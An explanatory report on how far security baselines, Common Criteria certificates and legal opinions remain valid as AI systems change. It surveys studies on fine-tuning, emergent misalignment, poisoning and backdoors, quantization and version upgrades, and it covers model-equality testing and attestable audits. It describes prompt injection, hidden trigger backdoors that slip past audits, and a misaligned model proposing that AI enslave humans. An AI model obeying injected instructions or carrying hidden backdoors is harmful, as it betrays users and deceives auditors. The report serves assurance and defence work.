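# What security baselines, certifications and legal compliance opinions establish about deployed AI systems

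## What a baseline, a certificate and a legal opinion each say

When organisations have to persuade a customer, a board or a regulator that the AI systems they deploy are sound, they tend to cite three kinds of document. A security baseline is a published minimum set of security requirements or controls. A certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a named object met named requirements when the body assessed it. A legal compliance opinion is a reasoned view, by a lawyer or a public authority, on how the law applies to stated facts about a system. The three are based on different evidence and go out of date in different ways, which matters for AI because owners and suppliers keep changing the systems after the documents are issued.

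Five questions bring out the differences:

| | Security baseline | Certification | Legal compliance opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | A class of systems, never one system in particular | Whatever the certificate names: a product version, a service, an organisation | A set of facts about a system, as somebody described them |
| Who issues it? | A standards body or government agency | An independent certification body | A lawyer or a public authority |
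| On what evidence? | Expert judgement about threats and useful controls | Tests, documents and audits, often of samples | Factual statements from others, read against the law |
| With what legal force? | None by itself; a law or contract can make it binding | None by itself; a law or contract can require it | A lawyer's opinion does not bind a court; the force of an authority's opinion depends on its powers |
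| For how long? | Until the publisher revises it | Until it expires or the issuer withdraws it | As of its date |

### Who does the assessing

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, including a product, process, service, set of data, person or organisation, so a reader of any certificate should first check which object it covers. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and a certificate against it covers the organisation's management system.

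The vocabulary then classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines its own object, either directly or through a consultant whose work it controls. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a user's interest in the object, as when a purchaser audits a supplier or a regulator acts to protect consumers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

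If the assessment succeeds, someone may issue a statement to that effect. ISO/IEC calls a first-party statement a declaration and a third-party statement a certification. The statement's scope is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. Surveillance means repeating assessment activities to keep the statement valid, usually through a surveillance audit, which is shorter than a full audit. The same document adds that the assurance a statement provides "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

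Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. It applies to the certifier and has no direct bearing on the product. ISO does not certify anyone, although companies often write as if it did. It also notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a body without it may still be reputable. A buyer who sees the word "certified" therefore still has to find out who issued the certificate and whether anyone checked the issuer.

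### What a baseline leaves open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes some of the most widely used baselines. NIST uses "control" to mean a single safeguard, such as keeping an audit log. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An organisation picks the baseline that matches its system and then tailors it, so NIST's glossary entry for *control baseline* describes the set of controls as a starting point.

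That glossary also defines a baseline as the hardware, software and documentation of a system at a given point in time. In a security report, this record of what one system had on a certain day is easy to confuse with the first meaning, which is what any system of a certain class ought to have.

General baselines say little about model weights or training data, so NIST is writing overlays, which adapt its controls to a particular technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, among them an organisation adapting a language-model assistant and an organisation running AI agents. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to follow an executive order that replaced the term in US government usage.)

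Publishing a baseline provides no evidence about any particular system. An organisation that writes "we follow the moderate baseline" has made a first-party claim, and the value of that claim depends on who checked the controls and how. The same is true of EN 304 223, a European baseline written for AI.

### A certificate tied to one version

Certificates issued under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, can be careful but narrow. In February 2026, Italy's national cybersecurity agency, the Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, certified a data backup program from Commvault. *Certificato n. 15/2026* (2026) covers only release CPR2025E (11.42.41) in its evaluated configuration.

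A laboratory in Budapest evaluated the product over fourteen months under the supervision of the Italian certification body. The evaluators used all of the developer's tests, added three, searched for publicly known vulnerabilities and designed five attack scenarios, including guessing usernames and gaining privileges that a user should not have. They concluded that the product resists an attacker with "basic attack potential" and found no exploitable vulnerability.

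That finding covers the program running on Windows Server 2019 and backing up one virtual machine, although the product can back up a whole group. The evaluation excluded the library that performs all the encryption, which had a separate validation. The Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale gives no warranty and warns in its report that the certification "is not a guarantee that no vulnerabilities exist".

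Such a certificate can also go out of date. *Certificate validity* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board, takes the strict view that a certificate is technically valid only when it is issued, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. The default five-year lifespan, which the paper calls "administrative validity", governs how long the product stays on the public list. To extend it, the holder needs a re-assessment against current attacks.

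The Common Criteria Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that when a product goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, the certificate does not apply to the new version. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, describes how a certificate can extend to an updated version, through either re-evaluation or a lighter procedure called certificate maintenance.

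The applicable route depends on the size of the change, which EU law now defines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as any change in the certified product or its environment that "may adversely impact the assurance expressed" in the certificate. Such a change should lead to re-evaluation. A minor change has no such effect, but several minor changes can add up to a major one. The Commission lists repairing an exploitable vulnerability in the product as an example of a major change, so a developer that fixes such a vulnerability may have a more secure product that is temporarily uncertified. The regulation also provides for re-assessing an unchanged product if the threats to it have changed.

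### What a lawyer's opinion rests on

The Joint Committee on Statement of Opinion Practices' *Core Opinion Principles* (2017) describes what American business lawyers do and do not promise in a "closing opinion", a letter that the lawyer for one side of a transaction gives to the other side when the deal closes. According to the California Lawyers Association's *A Message from the Opinions Committee*, the principles appeared in *The Business Lawyer* in 2019, and numerous bar groups approved the longer statement on which they draw. An opinion about an AI system need not take this form, and customs differ in other countries, but the principles are a good guide to what a reader should ask about any such opinion.

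An opinion under these principles expresses professional judgement about legal issues and does not guarantee what a court will decide. It covers only the matters and laws it addresses, as of its date, and the lawyer has no duty to update it. Only the addressee and anyone the lawyer expressly authorises may rely on it. If an AI supplier shows a customer an opinion that its lawyers wrote for the supplier, the customer learns something about the supplier's position but probably gains no right to rely on the opinion.

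A legal opinion is weaker on the facts than on the law. Lawyers seldom know first-hand how a system works, so the Joint Committee on Statement of Opinion Practices lets them use information from the client and others unless they know it to be false or unreliable. But a lawyer should not base an opinion on a statement that amounts to the legal conclusion itself. If a law requires "appropriate" security, for example, a lawyer who accepts the client's word that its security is appropriate has added nothing. The committee's principles also let lawyers handle matters outside their expertise by relying on an express assumption or on a certificate from a suitable source. Such a certificate is a signed statement of fact and need not be a third-party certification. The opinion letter may therefore assume that the system resists attack without any lawyer having examined whether it does.

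Business Law Today's *Customary Practice and Diligence in Legal Opinion Letters, and Cross-Border Comparisons* reports practitioners' advice that the recipient of a careless opinion might sue the lawyer who wrote it for misrepresentation, and that customary practice is an important part of the test for negligence. This gives lawyers a reason to check their facts carefully, but they are held to the standard of other lawyers, which falls well short of a penetration test.

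### A bank's assistant and its parts

A bank might offer its customers an AI assistant on its website and pay a supplier for access to the underlying model, rather than train its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this arrangement as a typical form of deployment. The report illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

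The bank's assistant has six parts that matter here:

- The underlying model, which the supplier trained.
- The system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the bank places ahead of every conversation.
- Retrieved data, such as fee schedules, which the software looks up and adds to the model's input.
- Tools, meaning functions the model can call, for example to look up a balance.
- Filters, which block harmful inputs or outputs.
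- Hosting, the servers and networks on which everything runs. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* puts it, the security of AI systems is "closely intertwined" with that of this infrastructure.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model is the trained parameters and architecture, and that the system is the model plus everything else, including an interface. By that definition, only the first item on the list is the model. The paper found that official and academic texts define "AI system" about twice as often as "AI model", and that the boundary between them is often unclear, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a change. Courts have had to draw that boundary anyway. In a Chinese case about AlienChat, a companion app whose developers were convicted over obscene output, the court placed the fault with the system's developer rather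 than the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the output.

### Security, safety and lawfulness

The bank's assistant can fail by accident or because someone attacks it, and the two kinds of failure call for different evidence. A test that would detect every accidental failure may not detect any attacks. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. It explains the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect that, the sender and receiver need a code that depends on a secret key.

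The bank has a safety problem in this sense if its assistant misstates an overdraft fee. It has a security problem if the assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a document and reveals another customer's data. This attack is called prompt injection. Lin and colleagues stress that safety and security interact, since a successful attack can cause the kind of harm that safety work tries to prevent.

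A secure system can still be unlawful, and an insecure one may break no law that anyone has yet applied to it. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT from operating in Italy because of how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. The ban did not require an attack or malfunction. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service would not affect it.

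### Four changes

Now suppose that the bank holds some statement about its assistant, and that one of four things happens.

(a) The bank fine-tunes the model, training it further on past customer conversations. Nobody has tested the resulting weights. If an attacker planted harmful examples in those conversations (data poisoning), the model may have learned from them.

(b) The supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The bank's prompt, filters and tools stay the same, and the bank may not know about the change unless the contract requires notice.

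(c) The bank keeps the same model but connects a new tool or data source. Access to incoming email, for example, would let outsiders put text in front of the model, and the power to make transfers would let an injected instruction move money.

(d) The bank redeploys the assistant for another use, such as helping staff to assess loan applications. No component has to change at all.

The last case shows why engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" Redeployment can leave the answer to the first question valid but reopen the second, because the old evidence concerned customers asking about fees.

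The text of a baseline stays the same through all four changes, but a different baseline may then apply to the bank. If the assistant gains the power to move money, a failure has a greater impact, and NIST's scheme requires stricter controls for systems with a higher impact level. The changes also don't affect whether a legal opinion was correct about the facts its author had, but the bank is responsible for noticing when those facts no longer describe the assistant. Redeployment could also make the assistant subject to laws that the opinion didn't cover. The EU AI Act has its own test for changes after release, called "substantial modification".

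Changes to the assistant would formally undermine a certificate on the Common Criteria pattern the most, though they would not necessarily make the assistant less secure. Fine-tuning or replacing the model would produce a version that the certificate does not name, a new tool would depart from the evaluated configuration, and a new use could break the assumptions about the operating environment. Under the European test, a change is major if it may adversely affect the assurance. Engineers can apply this test fairly well when they can trace what a code change affects. But fine-tuning can alter a very large number of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights which of the old test results still hold, so someone has to run the tests again.

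## Experiments on what changes to a model do to its tested security

Since 2023, researchers have tested models before and after fine-tuning, compression and version upgrades to measure the effects of these changes. Most of these experiments count how often the model complies with harmful requests, either stated plainly or disguised in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's safety training. The bank would also want to know how well its assistant resists prompt injection, a different property that these experiments do not measure directly. These experiments do test the assumption behind any reuse of an old result, which is that a behaviour trained into the weights will survive when the weights change.

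### Fine-tuning on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that much of the later work cites. It tested two models that are now obsolete, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers fine-tuned each model with one pass through public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

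| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset used its own system prompt. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Deliberate sabotage did much more damage than careless fine-tuning, with ten harmful examples raising the same model's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

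Results from later work on harmless data are less uniform. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four settings for each. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions after every pass through the data. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first one or two passes, then less common. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was worse on average. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about where they had started, and Qwen-3-4B, which had started with a high rate of harmful replies, had improved.

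Some of the apparent loss of safety came from the judge. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to answer the safety questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the Meta model that judged the replies, labelled many of these as unsafe, although a single letter cannot help anyone cause harm. A different judge, which checked whether the model had complied with the request rather than whether the reply was harmful, gave results that did not match Llama Guard's. A supplier that reports that fine-tuning left a model's safety intact should therefore say which questions and which judge it used.

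*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers hundreds of models in three families, fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. Even when the data had similar meaning, safety outcomes varied with the languages used for training and testing, largely independently of changes in general capability. If the bank fine-tuned on conversations in several languages and then retested only in English, it could easily miss a problem in the other languages.

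*DataShield* (2026) provides some evidence about the mechanism by examining the internal activations of Llama3-8B before and after harmless fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more likely to comply with both. This would explain why the damage is hard to predict from the training data, which may contain nothing about harmful requests.

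### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model to do one harmful thing can also make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the journal version in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the journal version, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers proposed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found the effect in other models too, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

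The 20% applies to a particular set of questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, varying considerably between questions. They also found that a model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If that holds more widely, testers might use it to choose which questions to test first. A retest confined to the task that the owner fine-tuned for would miss these bad answers.

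### Poisoned training data

The damage from Qi's harmless datasets was accidental, but an attacker who can insert documents into the training data can deliberately try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much of it.

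Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, designed to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. A hundred documents was not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

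The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to the bank's situation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and its general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary retest would have found nothing wrong.

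Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training would survive the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Two more recent results make it harder to rely on cleaning the data. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. In November, Clarke and colleagues reported in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective in small models.

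### Compression

Compression changes a model, though its owner may not think of it that way. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. The copy usually keeps the original's name and most of its ability.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared compressed 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals and found changes in both directions. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% before compression and 34.8% after. By that measure compression made it more secure, but the compressed model also refused more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. On a separate test of how easily refusals could be bypassed, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies rose from 18.0% to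 24.2%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

To find out why, Kaya altered the weights by random amounts of the same overall size as the rounding errors. On average this changed the models' behaviour very little, so the direction of the shift must depend on the particular errors that a compression method introduces. Another 4-bit format did not change the behaviour of either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B. A customer who knows only that a supplier serves a "4-bit" copy therefore cannot tell whether it refuses more or less than the original.

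In Kaya's control experiment, 8-bit copies, which are much closer to the originals, had no significant change in their overall rate of harmful replies. But the verdict still flipped on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, in both directions. A few changed answers are therefore to be expected when a model is retested after an update, and only the rate over many prompts shows whether its security has changed.

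The same caution applies to results in *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026). Qwen3-4B complied with 14.67% of 300 unsafe requests before compression, 19.00% after one compression method and 11.00% after another. These differences of 13 more requests and 11 fewer could be largely chance. The first method produced a larger change in a test with deceptive requests, raising the share the model went along with from 42.67% to 53.67%.

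*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine of them, output quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. An owner who checked only output quality could have approved all nine. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular compression methods. In milder formats, which kept at least five bits per weight, refusal rates moved by less than three points.

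Kaya and Kadadekar both tested compressed copies of Llama-3.2-3B and got opposite results. Kaya's 4-bit copy complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, whereas Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused harmful requests less often than the original, by about 23 percentage points. The compression methods and test prompts differed, so the results do not contradict each other, but neither would have reliably predicted the other. The models in these three papers have at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may react differently.

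### Version upgrades

A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful goals and two kinds of automated attack. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that the reply was harmful. The attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1.

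Which version is safest depends on what the customer needs it to refuse, because success rates in particular areas can change differently from the total. Cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of one attack on child-safety topics fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, while the overall rate tripled.

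The comparison between the Fable models is imperfect. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5, using a newer model to generate the attacks, and considers the direction of the change better supported than its size. Fable 5 also returned an empty response to 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty response can never count as harmful. The tests did not include the filters and monitoring that a deployer would normally add.

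*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports a similar lack of steady progress in four generations of Google's Gemma models. Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack in each of three runs. Attacks that had elicited harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. If a bank retested a new model by replaying the attacks that had broken its old one, nearly all of them would fail, and the new model would look very secure even if new attacks could break it as easily as the old one.

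Some changes clearly improve a model's test results. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter in commercial use that its developers updated six times as new threats appeared. Its score on one type of political misinformation rose from 21.56 to 98.98 within two updates, while its performance on general safety benchmarks held steady through all six. Keeping the original version so that an old test result still applied would also have kept the filter's weaknesses.

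### Testing harder before the change

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test, meaning one that looks only at inputs and outputs, can assure how a model will behave after an update. Owners therefore cannot avoid retesting, however thoroughly they test the original model this way. This is because different weights can compute exactly the same function. A toy model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answers as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6, so no black-box test can tell them apart. If an update adds 1 to the first number in each, one model then multiplies by 9 and the other by 12.

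A large network has far more room for hidden differences of this kind. Bakman and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately building fragile versions of two models. Their fragile Llama-3.2-3B replied safely to 95% of one set of harmful requests before a single small update on harmless data, and to 9% after it. The ordinary Llama-3.2-3B stayed at about 97%. The researchers do not claim that normal training produces such fragile models, and their ordinary models remained stable under nearly all of the single updates they tried. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee but does not show how often real updates go badly wrong.

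### Whether the running model is the tested one

An owner can only retest a model after a change if it knows the model has changed. When the owner holds the model's files, a cryptographic hash can show whether they have changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing even one weight gives a different string, and constructing a second file with the same string is computationally infeasible. The tester records the hash of the file it tested, and anyone can later recompute the hash and compare. EN 304 223 has a requirement on hashes for this reason. The recorded hash must come from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who could replace both the file and the record would go unnoticed.

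A new hash shows that a model's weights have changed, but not how much the change matters. A harmless correction and a planted backdoor both produce a completely different hash. The hash of the weights would stay the same if the bank connected its assistant to email or redeployed it to assess loans.

Customers who reach a model through an API, an interface to the supplier's servers, have no file to hash. They can only compare outputs, which vary from one request to the next because the model samples its words at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical problem. The customer collects replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference copy, and scores the similarity of any two replies to a prompt by counting the positions at which they match. The test then computes

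D = S(reference, reference) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(reference, API),

where S is the average similarity between replies from the two sources named. If both sources are the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. To see how large D could get by chance, the customer can shuffle the two sets of replies together many times and recompute it.

In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compression or watermarking about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the 31 (35%) differed from the weights Meta had published. Some were as far from the original as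 a different model would have been, though the test could not determine the cause. Liang disclosed having co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

The share of altered endpoints may well be different today, but the method is still useful, and each test cost less than a dollar. A closed model has no published weights to compare with, so the customer can use earlier replies from the same API as the reference. If the bank saved a few hundred replies on the day of its security assessment, it could later check whether the supplier had changed the model without telling the bank.

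Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test misses some alterations and covers only the prompts used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as different from OpenAI's. The paper warns against reading a pass as "certifying faithful serving".

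Stronger proof requires the supplier's cooperation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the security test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose memory is encrypted and which even the machine's operator cannot interfere with. The procedure has three steps:

1. The supplier loads the model, and the auditor loads the test code and data. Neither has to reveal its material to the other.
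2. The environment runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the code and the data to the result, and this statement goes into a public log.
3. When a customer uses the model, another such environment checks the model's hash against the log and refuses to run if it does not match. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

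The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Amazon's hardware. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The full-precision model on an ordinary graphics processor produced 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times the normal cost. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's maker.

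A more serious weakness is that the protocol lets a supplier have a compressed copy audited and then deploy the full model, on the grounds that the audit is "a valid approximation". The signed record would prove that the copy was made from the full model. That is not enough, because Kaya's and Kadadekar's results show that a compressed copy can refuse considerably more or fewer harmful requests than its original.

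| Method | What the checker needs | What a match shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The model file and a trusted record | The file is the one the tester recorded | Whether the server is running that file |
| Model equality testing | Replies from the API and from a reference | The test found no difference on these prompts | Subtle alterations and other prompts |
| Attestable audit | Special hardware and the supplier's cooperation | This model received this score and gave this reply | Whether the test was any good |

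Even perfect proof of which model is deployed would not show that the model is secure, because a vulnerable model also has a valid hash. Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor in a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its harmfulness rate on their ordinary benchmark was 4.2%, not far from the original model's 1.8%, but it rose to 63.3% when they added the trigger. An attestable audit using that benchmark would have recorded the 4.2% and correctly confirmed to customers that they were using the audited model, without detecting the backdoor.

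## The European baseline EN 304 223 and China's GB/T 45654

Retesting a changed system is useful only if somebody has decided what to test and which results are good enough. Europe's baseline for AI, EN 304 223, covers a wide range of attacks but sets no pass mark. China's baseline, GB/T 45654, does set many pass marks, though most of these apply to tests of whether a service produces prohibited content.

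### From a British code to a European standard

EN 304 223 is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI is one of three organisations that write official European standards. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the British trade association techUK, the standard builds on the UK government's Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The UK government consulted internationally on the Code in 2024.

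ETSI first issued its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then put the text through the longer approval procedure for a European Standard, which drew comments from national standards bodies in more than 30 countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). The definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", a remnant of the British original. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones of their own, but this did not make it law.

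While NIST is adapting its general controls to AI through overlays, ETSI wrote a separate set of requirements. It groups 13 principles under five phases of a system's life:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
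| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle contains numbered provisions, which ETSI assigns to particular roles. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system. A System Operator deploys or maintains one, and a Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of its data. ETSI also names End-users and Affected Entities, and the latter need not interact with the system.

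One organisation can hold several roles. The bank with the customer assistant is a System Operator because it deploys the assistant. It is arguably a Developer too, since it assembled the system from a model, prompts, filters and tools. If the bank fine-tuned the model, it would clearly be a Developer, because the definition includes anyone who adapts a model.

### Requirements and recommendations

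In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can decline and still claim to conform. The difference matters most in the provisions on testing and change:

| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers test everything they release (5.2.5-1), and operators test before deployment (5.2.5-2) | Both use independent security testers (5.2.5-2.1) |
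| Models already released | Developers and operators re-run evaluations on those they intend to use (5.2.3-3) | Developers share their test findings with operators (5.2.5-3) |
| Updates | Operators tell end-users before updating a model (5.2.3-4) | Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again (5.4.1-2) |
| External providers | Developers and operators investigate a provider before working with it (5.1.2-7) | They ensure that the provider follows the standard (5.1.2-7) |
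| Records | Developers keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3) | They log changes to system prompts and other configuration (5.2.4-3) |
| Monitoring | Operators log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | They analyse the logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2) |

An organisation can conform even if its own staff did all the testing, because independent testing is only a recommendation. Under the last row of the table, an operator could also conform if nobody reads the logs it keeps.

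The recommendation on major updates, provision 5.4.1-2, is harder to interpret because ETSI defines neither "major" nor "release". A customer could argue that an updated model is a newly released one, so provision 5.2.5-1 makes the new test compulsory. The supplier could reply that the recommendation would then serve no purpose, so an update must be something other than a release. A customer that wants a test after every update should put it in the contract.

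EN 304 223 does not set a pass mark for any test, or specify which attacks to try or how many attempts to make. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which no current language model does completely. Elsewhere, ETSI accepts that AI systems will remain riskier than other systems even after an organisation applies controls. It also lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls.

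If the bank tested its assistant, found that a tenth of prompt injections succeeded, and recorded a decision to accept the risk, it would meet the provision on testing before deployment. An assessor might object that the assistant does not withstand attacks, but the standard sets no numerical threshold that the bank would have missed. A second bank with the same assistant and less tolerance for risk might delay its launch, and both banks could claim to conform.

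ETSI plans to provide a method for such assessments in TS 104 216, a companion document on conformance assessment. EN 304 223 already refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating systems, but techUK described it as still in development when the standard came out. ETSI's May 2026 article mentions the guide to implementing the standard but not TS 104 216, and ETSI does not appear to have announced the document's publication since. For now, two assessors could apply different tests to the same system and both report that it conforms.

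In January 2026, ETSI launched TS 104 008, a separate specification for automated, continuous conformity assessment. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) described audits at a single point in time as "no longer sufficient" for AI that changes through updates and retraining. Continuous assessment could quickly show the bank that a result had changed, but the bank would still have to decide what result counts as secure enough, because EN 304 223 sets no threshold.

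### Why conforming does not create a presumption under the AI Act

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but following it does not by itself establish that a system complies with the EU AI Act. As the European Commission explained in its request for standards under the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the standard's reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. Even then, the presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

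In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that it asks one or more of the European standards organisations to develop a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference. ETSI's own approval of a standard is separate from that decision.

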